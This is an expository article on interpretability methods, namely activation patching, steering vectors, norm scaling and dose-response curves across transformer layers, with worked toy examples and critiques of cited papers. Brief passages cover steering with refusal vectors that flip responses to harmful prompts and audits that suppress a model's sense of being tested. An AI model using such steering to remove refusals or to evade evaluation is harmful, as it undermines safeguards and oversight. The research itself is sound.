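# How Changing a Language Model's Internal Representations at Different Layers Changes Its Output

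## What it means to change a layer and measure the output

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Most are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers that have the same design but different learned weights. Between layers, the model's internal state is a set of vectors. Anyone who has the model's weights can stop the computation at that point, change the vectors, and run the remaining layers on the changed state. Whether the output changes depends heavily on where in the stack the vectors were changed.

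Researchers change a layer and measure the output partly to explain a model's behaviour. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give the example of a model that refuses a request. The refusal might depend on an internal representation of toxicity, or on something that merely tends to accompany toxic text, such as the mention of a demographic group. A model that relies on toxicity itself is much more likely to behave sensibly on new requests. Researchers can test which one the refusal depends on by changing the candidate representation and checking whether the model still refuses. They also use the same operation to steer a model towards a behaviour without retraining it, which requires choosing which layers to change. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one measure to pick the layer for detecting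 a behaviour and another to pick the layers for steering it. A third use is auditing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes audits in which researchers suppress a model's internal representation of being in a test and check whether its behaviour changes. If it does not, the representation may have played no part, or the researchers may have suppressed it at the wrong layer.

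### From tokens to scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary, such as short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. A token's place in the text is its position. At each position the model keeps one vector, called the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and every layer adds to it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a residual stream of 2,880 numbers per position and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, with 36 layers in the larger of its two models and 24 in the smaller.

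Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions. It contains attention heads (64 per layer in the OpenAI models), and for a given position, each head computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones. The head applies a linear map to the vectors at those positions, sums them using the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at the given position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works within a single position. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original width.

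Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the updates for the common "pre-norm" design. With layers numbered from 1 to $L$, and $h_l$ standing for the residual stream after layer $l$, they are:

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1})), \qquad \hat h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l)), \qquad h_l = \hat h_l + m_l$$

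$\mathrm{Norm}$ is a normalization step. Its usual form today, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then rescales each entry by a learned factor. Only the copy going into a block is normalized, so the residual stream itself keeps its full size.

If one adds up all the updates, the final state turns out to be a plain sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l)$$

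where $h_0$ is the embedding. The model normalizes $h_L$ once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one column per vocabulary entry, which yields a score or logit for every possible next token. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Every position gets its own prediction of the token that follows it, and a model generating text uses the prediction at the last one.

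This additive picture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which treats the residual stream as a channel through which layers communicate. Layers can only add to the stream, so whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. The paper reports hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this.

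### Interventions and their effects

An intervention replaces an internal value during a run and lets the model recompute everything that depends on it. Researchers can skip a layer, copy in a state from a run on another text, or add a vector to a state. The change can affect only later layers at the same position and, through attention, later positions. Changing an early token's state after the last attention block therefore cannot affect the prediction at the final token, however large the change is.

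The effect of an intervention is the output with the change minus the output without it. For the output one needs a single number, and the logit of one token is an awkward choice because logits have no absolute scale: adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability as it was. A logit difference avoids the problem. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, use it for prompts about the calendar. Where $\gamma$ is the original answer and $\gamma'$ the answer that the intervention should produce, the effect is

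$$[\mathrm{logit}_{\text{after}}(\gamma') - \mathrm{logit}_{\text{after}}(\gamma)] - [\mathrm{logit}_{\text{before}}(\gamma') - \mathrm{logit}_{\text{before}}(\gamma)]$$

Suppose a prompt asks which month comes two months after January, and a researcher alters the model's state at "January" to resemble "February". This should make April gain on March. If March's logit stays at 12 while April's rises from 9 to 11, then April's logit minus March's goes from −3 to −1, which is an effect of +2. A positive effect is a shift in the intended direction, even if it is too small to change the model's answer, which here is still March. A negative effect is a shift in the opposite direction, and a null effect is no measurable shift.

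The sign of the difference depends on the order of subtraction, which varies between papers. Mueller and colleagues use the reverse order, untouched output minus changed output. This suits ablation, the removal of a component. If the component supported the answer, removing it lowers the answer's score, so their order gives a positive number, while changed minus untouched gives a negative one. A reader has to know the order of subtraction and the direction of change the researcher intended to tell whether a negative number in a table of ablations is unexpected.

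To make a layer profile, researchers repeat an intervention at one layer after another and plot its effect against the layer. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) plots these curves for added vectors and calls them "steering profiles".

An effect can reach the output by two routes. Let a researcher add a vector $v$ to the residual stream at the last position after layer $l$. By the sum above, the final state there changes by

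$$\Delta h_L = v + \sum_{k>l} (\Delta a_k + \Delta m_k)$$

The vector $v$ reaches the unembedding unchanged, and its contribution to the logits is the direct effect. The remaining terms are the changes in the later blocks' outputs caused by their changed input, and the contribution of these terms to the logits is the indirect effect. If the researcher adds $v$ at an earlier token position, the $v$ term is absent at the last position, so the whole effect on the next token is indirect.

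The general definitions, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, take them over from the study of causation, apply to any component. Let $Y(z, m)$ be the output when the component has value $z$ and everything else in the model has values $m$, and let primes mark the values in the changed run. Then

$$\text{total} = Y(z', m') - Y(z, m)$$

$$\text{direct} = Y(z', m) - Y(z, m)$$

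$$\text{indirect} = Y(z, m') - Y(z, m)$$

To measure a component's direct effect, researchers change the component and hold everything else at its original values. For the indirect effect, they restore the component but keep the values the rest of the model took after the change. The two effects add up to the total effect only if the output is a sum of separate contributions. The final normalization means this is not exactly true, because its divisor depends on the whole vector, so McGrath and colleagues fix the divisor at its value from the unchanged run when they compute direct effects.

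Mueller and colleagues use "indirect effect" to mean the entire change in the output when one alters a component. This is the total effect as defined above, with the sign reversed. Both usages are valid. Mueller and colleagues start from the input, so they count any influence that passes through an internal component as indirect, while McGrath and colleagues start from the component itself.

### A model with three layers

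In a toy model small enough to compute by hand, the same vector can have no effect, a positive effect or a negative effect on the output, depending on the layer. The model's state has two coordinates: $c$, which represents a concept, and $o$, the output score. The model has no normalization. Layer 1 overwrites $c$ with a value $x$ taken from the input, layer 2 adds $2c$ to $o$, and layer 3 subtracts $c$ from $o$.

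A layer can overwrite a value even in an architecture where layers can only add. If the old value is $c$, layer 1 can replace it with $x$ by adding $x - c$. For example, an attention head could bring in $x$ from an earlier position, so that no change to $c$ at the current position can alter $x$.

Let $x = 3$ and let the state $(c, o)$ start at (1, 0). Layer 1 changes it to (3, 0), layer 2 to (3, 6) and layer 3 to (3, 3), so the output is 3. Each unit of $c$ adds two points to the score at layer 2 and subtracts one at layer 3, so the concept raises the score on balance. A researcher who wants a higher score might reasonably try adding 1 to $c$. The table shows the state, including the added 1, for each place where the researcher might add it.

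| Where 1 is added to $c$ | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | (3, 0) | (3, 6) | (3, 3) | 3 | |
| Before layer 1 | (3, 0) | (3, 6) | (3, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | (4, 0) | (4, 8) | (4, 4) | 4 | +1 |
| After layer 2 | (3, 0) | (4, 6) | (4, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| After layer 3 | (3, 0) | (3, 6) | (4, 3) | 3 | 0 |

Adding the vector before layer 1 has no effect on the output score because layer 1 cancels whatever is in $c$. Adding it after layer 1 gives a result of 2 − 1 = +1 because both layers that use $c$ come later. Adding the same vector after layer 2 lowers the score because only the subtraction is left. Adding it after layer 3 changes the final value of $c$ but not the score, because no later layer uses $c$ and the score does not include it. The zeros at the two ends of the profile therefore have different causes, which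 can't be distinguished from the output alone.

Since the output score is $o$ and the researcher changes only $c$, the direct effect is zero in every row and the whole effect is indirect. Adding 1 to $o$ instead would raise the output by 1 at every depth, and all of that effect would be direct because no layer takes $o$ as an input. A profile therefore depends on the vector added as much as on the layers. Removing layer 2's contribution subtracts 6 from $o$ and lowers the output from 3 to −3. No later layer's contribution changes, so the whole effect of −6 is direct.

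The researcher can still raise the score in the negative row by subtracting 1 from $c$ after layer 2. In the toy model, doubling the addition also doubles the effect. This may not hold in real models because of their normalization, attention weights and the non-linear function in the MLP.

The toy example also shows why layer numbering is worth checking. In Csordás and colleagues' notation, $h_l$ is the state that enters layer $l$, but *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the index $l$ for the state that leaves it. Under these two conventions, two researchers could both add the vector "at layer 2" and correctly report different outputs, +1 and −1.

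### Reading a state without changing it

Two common tools inspect the state at a given depth without changing it. One, the logit lens, applies the model's final normalization and unembedding to an intermediate state, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. In the toy example, it reads off $o$, which is 0 after layer 1, 6 after layer 2, and 3 at the end. It does not detect a change to $c$ after layer 1, even though that change will raise the output. The method also assumes that all layers represent things in the same coordinates. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) identifies this as a weakness, since the way a model represents a feature may drift from layer to layer, and proposes a learned correction for each layer. The more recent Jacobian lens also tries to address this drift.

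A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a model's internal states. To probe for sentiment, an example from Ferrando and colleagues, a researcher would collect the states that a model produces at some layer for positive and negative sentences, train the classifier on them, and check its accuracy on sentences it has not seen. High accuracy shows that the state at that layer carries the information, but not that the model uses it, as both Ferrando and colleagues and Haim and McNamee note. In the toy model, for example, a probe could recover $c$ perfectly after layer 3, even though adding to $c$ there does not change the output.

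## Choosing what to change: skipping, replacing or adding

To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change its internal state. The kind of change determines how to interpret a null, positive or negative effect.

### Five interventions

In the formulas below, $h_{l,i}$ is the residual stream after layer $l$ at position $i$, and $w_{l,i}$ is what layer $l$ adds there, the sum of its attention and MLP outputs. The arrow means "is replaced by", and $\hat v$ is a direction vector of length 1. A bar marks an average over many prompts, and "donor" marks a value from a run on another prompt.

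| Intervention | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a layer | $h_{l,i} \leftarrow h_{l-1,i}$ at every position | Does the output depend on what this layer adds? |
| Replacing a state with an average | $h_{l,i} \leftarrow \bar h_l$ | Do later layers still use what is specific to this prompt in this state? |
| Patching from a donor run | $h_{l,i} \leftarrow h_{l,i}^{\text{donor}}$ | Does this state carry the difference between the two prompts? |
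| Removing a direction | $h_{l,i} \leftarrow h_{l,i} - (h_{l,i}\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$ | Do later layers use this one part of the state? |
| Adding a steering vector | $h_{l,i} \leftarrow h_{l,i} + \alpha \hat v$ | Can this direction move the output? |

Skipping a layer means setting its contribution $w_l$ to zero. Setting the state $h_l$ to zero removes much more, because it deletes the embedding and everything the earlier layers added. Replacing the state with an average over different prompts deletes less, because the average keeps what their states have in common. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls averages slightly more principled than zeros, because zero has no special meaning inside the model.

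Replacing a state with zeros or an average disturbs all the information it carries. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", this includes the language, the landmark, and the fact that a location should follow. Patching lets a researcher choose which of these to change. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, a donor run on "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while a donor run on the Italian translation changes only the language. However, such a patch cannot reveal a component that responds the same way to both prompts.

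Removing a direction is an even narrower change. If the state is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), the new state is (0, 4). Adding the same direction to the original state with $\alpha = 10$ gives (13, 4). The two tests can give different results, because removing the direction from a state of (0, 4) would change nothing, while adding it might change the output a great deal.

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) built a steering vector in the usual way, by averaging the difference between the model's states on prompts with good news and on neutral versions of them, then scaling the result to length 1. With $\alpha = 10$, adding this vector shifted between 92% and 100% of 50 unrelated neutral sentences towards words such as "congratulations" in three small models. Later layers evidently respond to this direction. The experiment doesn't show whether the models use it to process real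 good news, because the added vector may produce states that no ordinary prompt would.

### A layer's contribution and the state after it

Researchers can patch either a layer's contribution or the whole state after that layer. Patching the contribution gives the new state $h_{l-1,i} + w_{l,i}^{\text{donor}}$, which still contains everything the recipient's earlier layers added. Patching the whole state replaces those earlier contributions with the donor's as well.

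The toy model from the previous section (layer 1 sets $c$ to $x$, layer 2 adds $2c$ to the score, layer 3 subtracts $c$) shows how much this matters. The recipient is the original run, with $x = 3$ and an output of 3. The donor is a run with $x = 5$, which passes through the states (5, 0), (5, 10) and (5, 5) and outputs 5.

| Layer | Output after patching the state | Output after patching only the contribution |
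|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |

Patching the state always gives the donor's output. Patching only layer 3's contribution lowers the recipient's score to 1, even though the donor's score is higher than the recipient's. In the donor run, layer 3 subtracts 5 from a score of 10. In the recipient run, the score before layer 3 is only 6, so subtracting 5 leaves 1.

Real models show a similar gap between replacing the whole state and replacing one block's output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. For cases where the model obeyed, the paper replaced the state at one position with the state from a run without the instruction. Doing this at layers up to 17 changed the word's probability by less than 0.01, but doing it at layer 27 raised the probability by 0.38. Replacing only the output of an attention block never changed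 the probability by more than 0.10. The late state carries the accumulated effect of the instruction, which no single attention block at that position supplies.

A profile of state patches therefore shows by which layer the information has arrived, but not which layers added it. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) reports this limit for Llama-3.1-8B. State patches showed that the information determining whether the model answers from the prompt or from its own knowledge was in place after layer 16. The researchers had to patch attention outputs to find that layers 13 to 16 had added it.

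### From mediation analysis to patching

Patching grew out of causal mediation analysis, a method for separating the routes by which a cause produces its effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also give patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects the disease. The aspirin is a mediator because part of the drug's effect passes through it. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a prompt and a model's output.

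They measured gender bias as the ratio $y$ of the probability of "he" to that of "she". After "The nurse said that", a model gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so $y \approx 0.14$. With "man" in place of "nurse", $y$ was about 13.1, which gives a total effect of 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6. The indirect effect, in the sense that Mueller and colleagues use, is the part that passes through the mediator. To measure it, one runs the "nurse" prompt but gives the mediator the value it has in the "man" run, $z_{\text{man}}$:

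$$\text{indirect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse},\, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1$$

This is activation patching with "man" as the donor.

Vig and colleagues had already found that the layers with the largest effects depend on which component is changed. In GPT-2 small, changing the attention weights of 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing them all, and the first six heads they selected were in layers 4 and 5 of 12. Changing neurons had the largest effects in the embedding and the first layer. The attention and neuron experiments used different sentences, so their results are only roughly comparable.

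Later researchers, including those who used patching to trace where models recall facts, often corrupted a prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings and then restored one component at a time. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with swapping in a similar word, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Their procedure has three runs: a clean one, a corrupted one, and a corrupted one with a clean value patched in. Where $\mathrm{LD}$ is the logit difference between the clean and the corrupted prompt's answers, the restored share is

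$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

When Zhang and Nanda patched MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL, adding noise gave a peak effect two to five times as high as swapping words did. They suspected that noise puts the model in states unlike any that occurred in training, and they recommended swapping words and measuring logit differences. They tested only restoring clean values, not the reverse.

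A year later, Heimersheim and Nanda explained what the two directions test. Restoring a clean value in a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether that value is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while putting a corrupted value into a clean run ("noising") tests whether the clean value is necessary. If the behaviour needs both component A and component B, restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough, restoring A brings the behaviour back and corrupting A does nothing. A component can therefore have no effect in one direction and a large effect in the other.

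When researchers patch whole states at a single layer, restoring one position in the corrupted run produces the same states, and so the same output, as corrupting every other position in the clean run. Restoring a position therefore tests whether its clean state is enough without the others, while corrupting it tests whether the rest are enough without it. In *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), restoring the states at certain marker tokens before layer 13 recovered less than 5% of the correct answer's lead, because the marker positions took in information from corrupted names elsewhere in the text in layers 13 to 16, which undid the repair.

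Researchers today often patch in both directions and add controls. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports such experiments on three small models. The researchers chose the layers on 128 calibration questions and then tested them on 512 others. They also replaced states with themselves, which should change nothing, and added random vectors of equal length to measure the effect of any disturbance of that size. Some researchers still use the term mediation analysis. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) use the method to select attention heads for steering in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*.

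Patching one component at a time leaves open whether its effect would be the same if another component changed too. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, test this with four runs. If $Y$ is the output and primes mark patched values, they compute

$$T = Y(A', B') - Y(A', B) - Y(A, B') + Y(A, B)$$

which is zero when B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed. For two groups of attention heads in GPT-2 small, $T$ was typically 2.6% of B's usual effect, with peaks of about 17% in a typical run. That is close to additive, but Kadu and colleagues held B's output fixed in every run, so the figure leaves out anything A does by changing B. An ordinary patch to an early layer includes that route, and adding up the effects of single layers may therefore count the same influence twice.

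### What full replacement must give

Some profiles follow from the architecture alone. Let $H_l$ stand for the states at all positions after layer $l$, and let $F_l$ be the function that the remaining layers and the unembedding compute. The recipient's output is $F_l(H_l)$ and the donor's is $F_l(H_l^{\text{donor}})$. If a researcher replaces the state at every position, the patched output is

$$F_l(H_l \leftarrow H_l^{\text{donor}}) = F_l(H_l^{\text{donor}}) = \text{the donor's output}$$

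This holds for every layer, because the later layers have no other source of information about the prompt. The profile is therefore a flat line at 100%, provided the two prompts have the same number of tokens and the software does not reuse attention data stored during the recipient's run. The profile can vary with depth only if the replacement is partial, for example if it covers only some positions or only one layer's contribution.

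Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, obtained this flat line in an 18-layer transformer that makes predictions from tables. Replacing the full residual stream restored about 100% of the prediction at every layer, which they considered "consistent with a highly distributed representation". The result is equally consistent with a representation at a single position, and a transformer with random weights would give the same line. It is therefore a good test of the code but provides no evidence about the representation. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) calls all-position patching uninformative for this reason and patches only the last token before the model's choice.

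Even then, the architecture determines both ends of the profile. After the last layer, only the state at the last position affects the next token, so replacing it must give exactly the donor's output. Before the first layer, that state is the embedding of the last token, so replacing it changes nothing if both prompts end in the same token. The profile must then go from 0% to 100%, and we can only learn how it changes in between. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) describes patching after a certain layer as equivalent to "hard-coding" the donor's output.

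The check can also expose an incomplete description. In the method section, Venkatesh describes replacing the residual stream at a layer with the clean one and does not limit this to certain positions. Replacing it at every position would have the same effect at every layer, so only rounding errors would determine which layer had the largest effect. Yet Venkatesh reports peaks at 14–27% of the model's depth for bad news and 53–66% for good news. The appendix plots effects separately for each layer and position, so Venkatesh apparently patched one position at a time, which can produce effects that vary by layer.

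### A profile that does not fit its description

The same check raises a harder problem for Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*. They ran six Qwen and Llama models on pairs of prompts, such as requests for a tutorial on making a bomb and on making a book. At one layer after another, they replaced states from the harmful run with those from the harmless run. Their measure is how much closer this brings the next-token probabilities to those of the harmless run:

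$$\mathrm{IE}(l) = \lVert P_{\text{harmful}} - P_{\text{harmless}} \rVert_1 - \lVert P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{harmless}} \rVert_1$$

Each term is the sum of the absolute differences over the whole vocabulary, so it lies between 0 and 2. The effect was near zero in middle layers, positive in late layers and negative in the last layer. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that late layers produce harmful content along with a signal about it, and that the last layer acts as a gate, using that signal to determine whether the model complies or refuses.

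According to the method section, the intervention replaces "all hidden states" at a layer, "independent of individual token positions". Taken literally, this makes the patched output equal to the harmless one, so the second term is zero and the effect equals the first term at every layer. If the two original distributions were 0.9 apart, for instance, the profile would be flat at 0.9 and could not fall to zero in the middle or turn negative.

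Their case study of the bomb and book prompts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct supports the same conclusion. The effect was 0.11 at layer 20, 0.26 at layer 22, 0.13 at layer 24 and −0.08 at layer 27, the last. Full replacement would have given the same effect and the same most likely token at all four layers. The most likely token was "calor" without any intervention, a full stop with a line break at layer 20, "shelter" at layers 22 and 24, and "shell" at layer 27. "Calor", "shelter" and "shell" all make sense after "bomb", as in "bomb calorimeter" (a laboratory instrument), "bomb shelter" and "bombshell". The later layers apparently still had access to the word "bomb", which full replacement would have erased.

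The results don't seem to fit a replacement of only the state at the last position. That could explain the weak effect in the middle layers and the rise after them, but the effect would then have to be largest at the last layer, where the researchers report a negative one. The case study doesn't fit either. Its two prompts differ only in their last word and the article before it, so if the text ended there, replacing the last state would have removed "bomb" at any layer.

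A likelier explanation is that they replaced only each layer's contribution. At the last layer $L$, the patched state would then differ from the donor's by

$$h_{L-1} - h_{L-1}^{\text{donor}}$$

whereas the unpatched state differs from it by

$$(h_{L-1} - h_{L-1}^{\text{donor}}) + (w_L - w_L^{\text{donor}})$$

If the last layer normally cancels part of the difference between the two runs, patching its contribution undoes this cancellation and moves the output away from the donor's. In layer 3 of the toy model, for example, patching moves the recipient's score from 2 points away from the donor's to 4 points away, so the effect on Ganguli and Moraffah's measure is 2 − 4 = −2. They also patched the outputs of MLP blocks before the model adds them to the residual stream, and found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with an effect of about 0.15 in late layers and a strongly negative effect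 in the last.

A coding error could also explain the result at the last layer. In Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library, the final entry in the list of hidden states from a Llama or Qwen model has already passed through the final normalization. If a researcher copies that entry into the output of the last layer, the model normalizes it a second time and no longer produces the donor's output. This error would not explain the results at the other layers.

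The paper links to no code, so none of these explanations can be confirmed. It also does not explain how the researchers matched positions when two prompts had different numbers of tokens, or whether they used the chat format that the instruction-tuned models expect. The sample outputs suggest they did not use that format, since the model continues the bomb request with "explosive device made by" instead of answering it. If so, the change from "calor" to "shelter" is a change in how the model continues a phrase, which is weak evidence about refusal and compliance. If the researchers patched only contributions, the late layers do help produce the difference between the two predictions, but the negative effect at the last layer could be explained without a gate.

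## Making effects comparable across layers

A sweep across layers can produce a misleading profile even when the code is correct. Suppose a researcher adds the same vector after each layer in turn and the effect fades with depth. The late layers may not respond to the vector, or the vector may be too short to matter there, because residual stream vectors usually get longer from layer to layer.

### Why the same vector is a smaller change later

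*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works out the simplest case of this growth. If every layer adds a vector of length 1 in an independent random direction, the squared lengths add up, so after $L$ layers the stream's length (or norm) is about $\sqrt{L}$: 2 after four layers and 8 after 64. As *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains, growth is faster if the additions tend to point the same way as the stream. The length can then grow by a nearly constant amount per layer.

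The norm grows by quite different amounts in different models. Over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analysed, it grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base, but only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a design that rescales the stream to keep its size roughly constant. Researchers therefore have to measure the growth in the model they are studying.

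An added vector of length 10, orthogonal to a state of length 20, turns that state by $\arctan(10/20)$, or about 27 degrees. It turns a state of length 200 by only about 3 degrees. The angle matters because normalization leaves each block with only the state's direction. (For the same reason, norm growth may help explain why deep layers contribute little.)

Researchers often compute a new vector at each layer, and these vectors can also get longer in later layers. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) measured the size of the change relative to the original state, $\lVert h'-h\rVert/\lVert h\rVert$. Strong interventions in Granite-4.1-8B were much larger by this measure in the later layers. Using an unscaled coefficient can therefore overstate the effect of late layers as easily as that of early ones.

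### What each remedy holds fixed

In this table, $\hat v$ is the unit-length steering direction, $\hat u$ is the direction of the part of $h$ orthogonal to $\hat v$, and $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average states for two contrasting sets of prompts.

| Method | New state | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | $h + \alpha\hat v$ | The length of the added vector |
| Scaling to the norm | $h + c\lVert h\rVert\hat v$ | The vector's length as a fraction of the state's |
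| Rotation | $\lVert h\rVert(\gamma\hat v + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,\hat u)$ | The state's length and its final angle to $\hat v$ |
| Natural difference | $h + c(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$ | The step as a multiple of the average difference between the prompts |

The simplest way to make effects comparable across layers is to measure the steering vector's length relative to the norm of the model's internal state. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reports the fraction $\eta = |\alpha|\,m_l/r_l$, where $m_l$ is the length of the steering vectors at layer $l$ and $r_l$ is the average length of an unsteered state. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the vector at each position to the norm of the state at that position. Using an average or individual norms can give different results because norms vary within a text. At layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen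 (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured an average norm of about 1,577 over prompt tokens and 840 over generated tokens. A vector of length 500 is 32% of the average norm for prompt tokens and 60% of the average for generated tokens.

Vectors scaled to the same fraction of the state's length can still turn it by different angles. A vector half as long as the state turns it by 27 degrees if the two are orthogonal, and not at all if they already point the same way. Rotating the state sets the angle directly, and results in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) support focusing on the angle. In seven models, probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity worked about as well on states rescaled to length 1 as on the originals, while probes given only the length did little better than chance.

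But keeping the length constant means that strengthening $\hat v$ shrinks the rest of the state. For example, rotating a state orthogonal to $\hat v$ to $\gamma = 0.7$ shrinks everything else in it to $\sqrt{1-0.49}$, or 71%, of its former size. When Aparin and Gaintseva let the state grow by 20% at this setting, perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text) fell by a factor of about 1.8, with little change in the behaviour they were steering. They steered only at 75% depth, so the best trade-off may differ at other depths.

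When strength is measured in units of the natural difference, $c = 1$ moves the state by the full average distance between, for example, prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it answers. *Genesis Steering* (2026) found that refusal vectors in Tülu-3-8B needed a $c$ between 0.8 and 2.5 to flip the model's response to a typical harmful prompt. Most of this variation came from the vectors' lengths, which ranged from 2.8 to 5.9, so longer vectors looked more efficient because of their length rather than their direction. This method also makes it hard to compare layers. A layer where the prompts barely differ gets a short vector, which may have a small effect because it is short or because later layers respond weakly to it.

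### When scaling misleads

Scaling a vector to the state's norm at each layer can also distort a profile. A vector's direct effect depends on its length relative to the final state, so a vector of fixed length has roughly the same direct effect at every layer. A vector scaled to half the norm has length 10 where the state has length 20, and length 100 where the state has length 200. The longer vector has ten times the direct effect, even if no later layer responds to either. A norm-scaled profile therefore tends to rise with depth when the vector itself favours the target tokens.

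This may partly explain a result in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* by Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026). They steered models towards concepts such as Paris and measured the probability of matching words. With norm-scaled vectors, the effect rose with depth and peaked in late layers.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, steered Gemma-2-2B with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break internal states down into a large set of directions. They tried the same coefficients, from 0.25 to 20, at each layer and looked for the smallest one that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. At layer 24, 92% of the way through the model, the outputs became incoherent. The researchers attribute this to the norm, which was about 188 there and 75 at layer 22, so each coefficient applied about 2.5 times as much force as at layer 22.

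If the coefficients were multiples of the state's norm at each layer, a coefficient of 2 meant a vector of length 376 at layer 24 and 150 at layer 22. Each vector was twice as long as the state at its layer, but the consequences were very different. The longer vector's larger direct effect could explain this.

However, the paper's formula for the intervention, $h + \alpha v$, does not include the norm. If the code followed the formula, the same coefficient was a smaller fraction of the state at layer 24, so the collapse needs another explanation. The norms are also puzzling because Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured about 772 at layer 20 of the same model, averaged over all prompt positions. Khan and colleagues recommend calibrating the coefficients separately for each layer, which is sensible whether or not the code followed the formula.

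### Dose-response curves

Researchers still need to try several strengths, whichever scaling rule they use. A dose-response curve plots the effect against the strength of the intervention at one layer. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derive the shapes of such curves in a simplified model where the logits are a matrix times the state. Adding $\alpha v$ then changes every logit in proportion to $\alpha$, but the probabilities don't change proportionally because they must add up to 1.

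Suppose the tokens "table", "glad" and "ecstatic" have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and each unit of steering towards happiness adds 0, 2 and 3 to these logits.

| Strength | P("table") | P("glad") | P("ecstatic") | Logit of "glad" minus "table" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 12% | 2% | −2 |
| 1 | 42% | 42% | 16% | 0 |
| 2 | 6% | 47% | 47% | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 27% | 73% | 4 |
| 4 | 0.03% | 12% | 88% | 6 |

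The probability of "glad" rises until "ecstatic" overtakes it. At strength 4 it is back where it started, so a researcher who measured only that value would report no effect. The combined probability of the two happy words rises from 13% to almost 100% along an S-shaped curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in their model, the probability of most individual tokens rises and then falls, while the total probability of the target concept follows an S-curve. They also prove that the model's average prediction error grows with $\alpha^2$ when $\alpha$ is near zero. Doubling a weak intervention therefore doubles its effect on the logit difference but quadruples the added error.

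A real transformer has more layers after the intervention, and the researchers work out what happens there at extreme strengths. They add $v$ at every position and write the final state as

$$h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$$

where $R(\alpha)$ is everything that later layers add. Each block receives a normalized input, whose length stays within a fixed bound however large $\alpha$ becomes. This also bounds the block's output, and since there are only finitely many blocks, $R(\alpha)$ is bounded too. The term $\alpha v$ has no such limit. If $h$ and $R(\alpha)$ together never exceed a length of 300, for instance, an added vector of length 3,000 leaves the final state within about 6 degrees of $v$. As $\alpha$ grows, the logits approach

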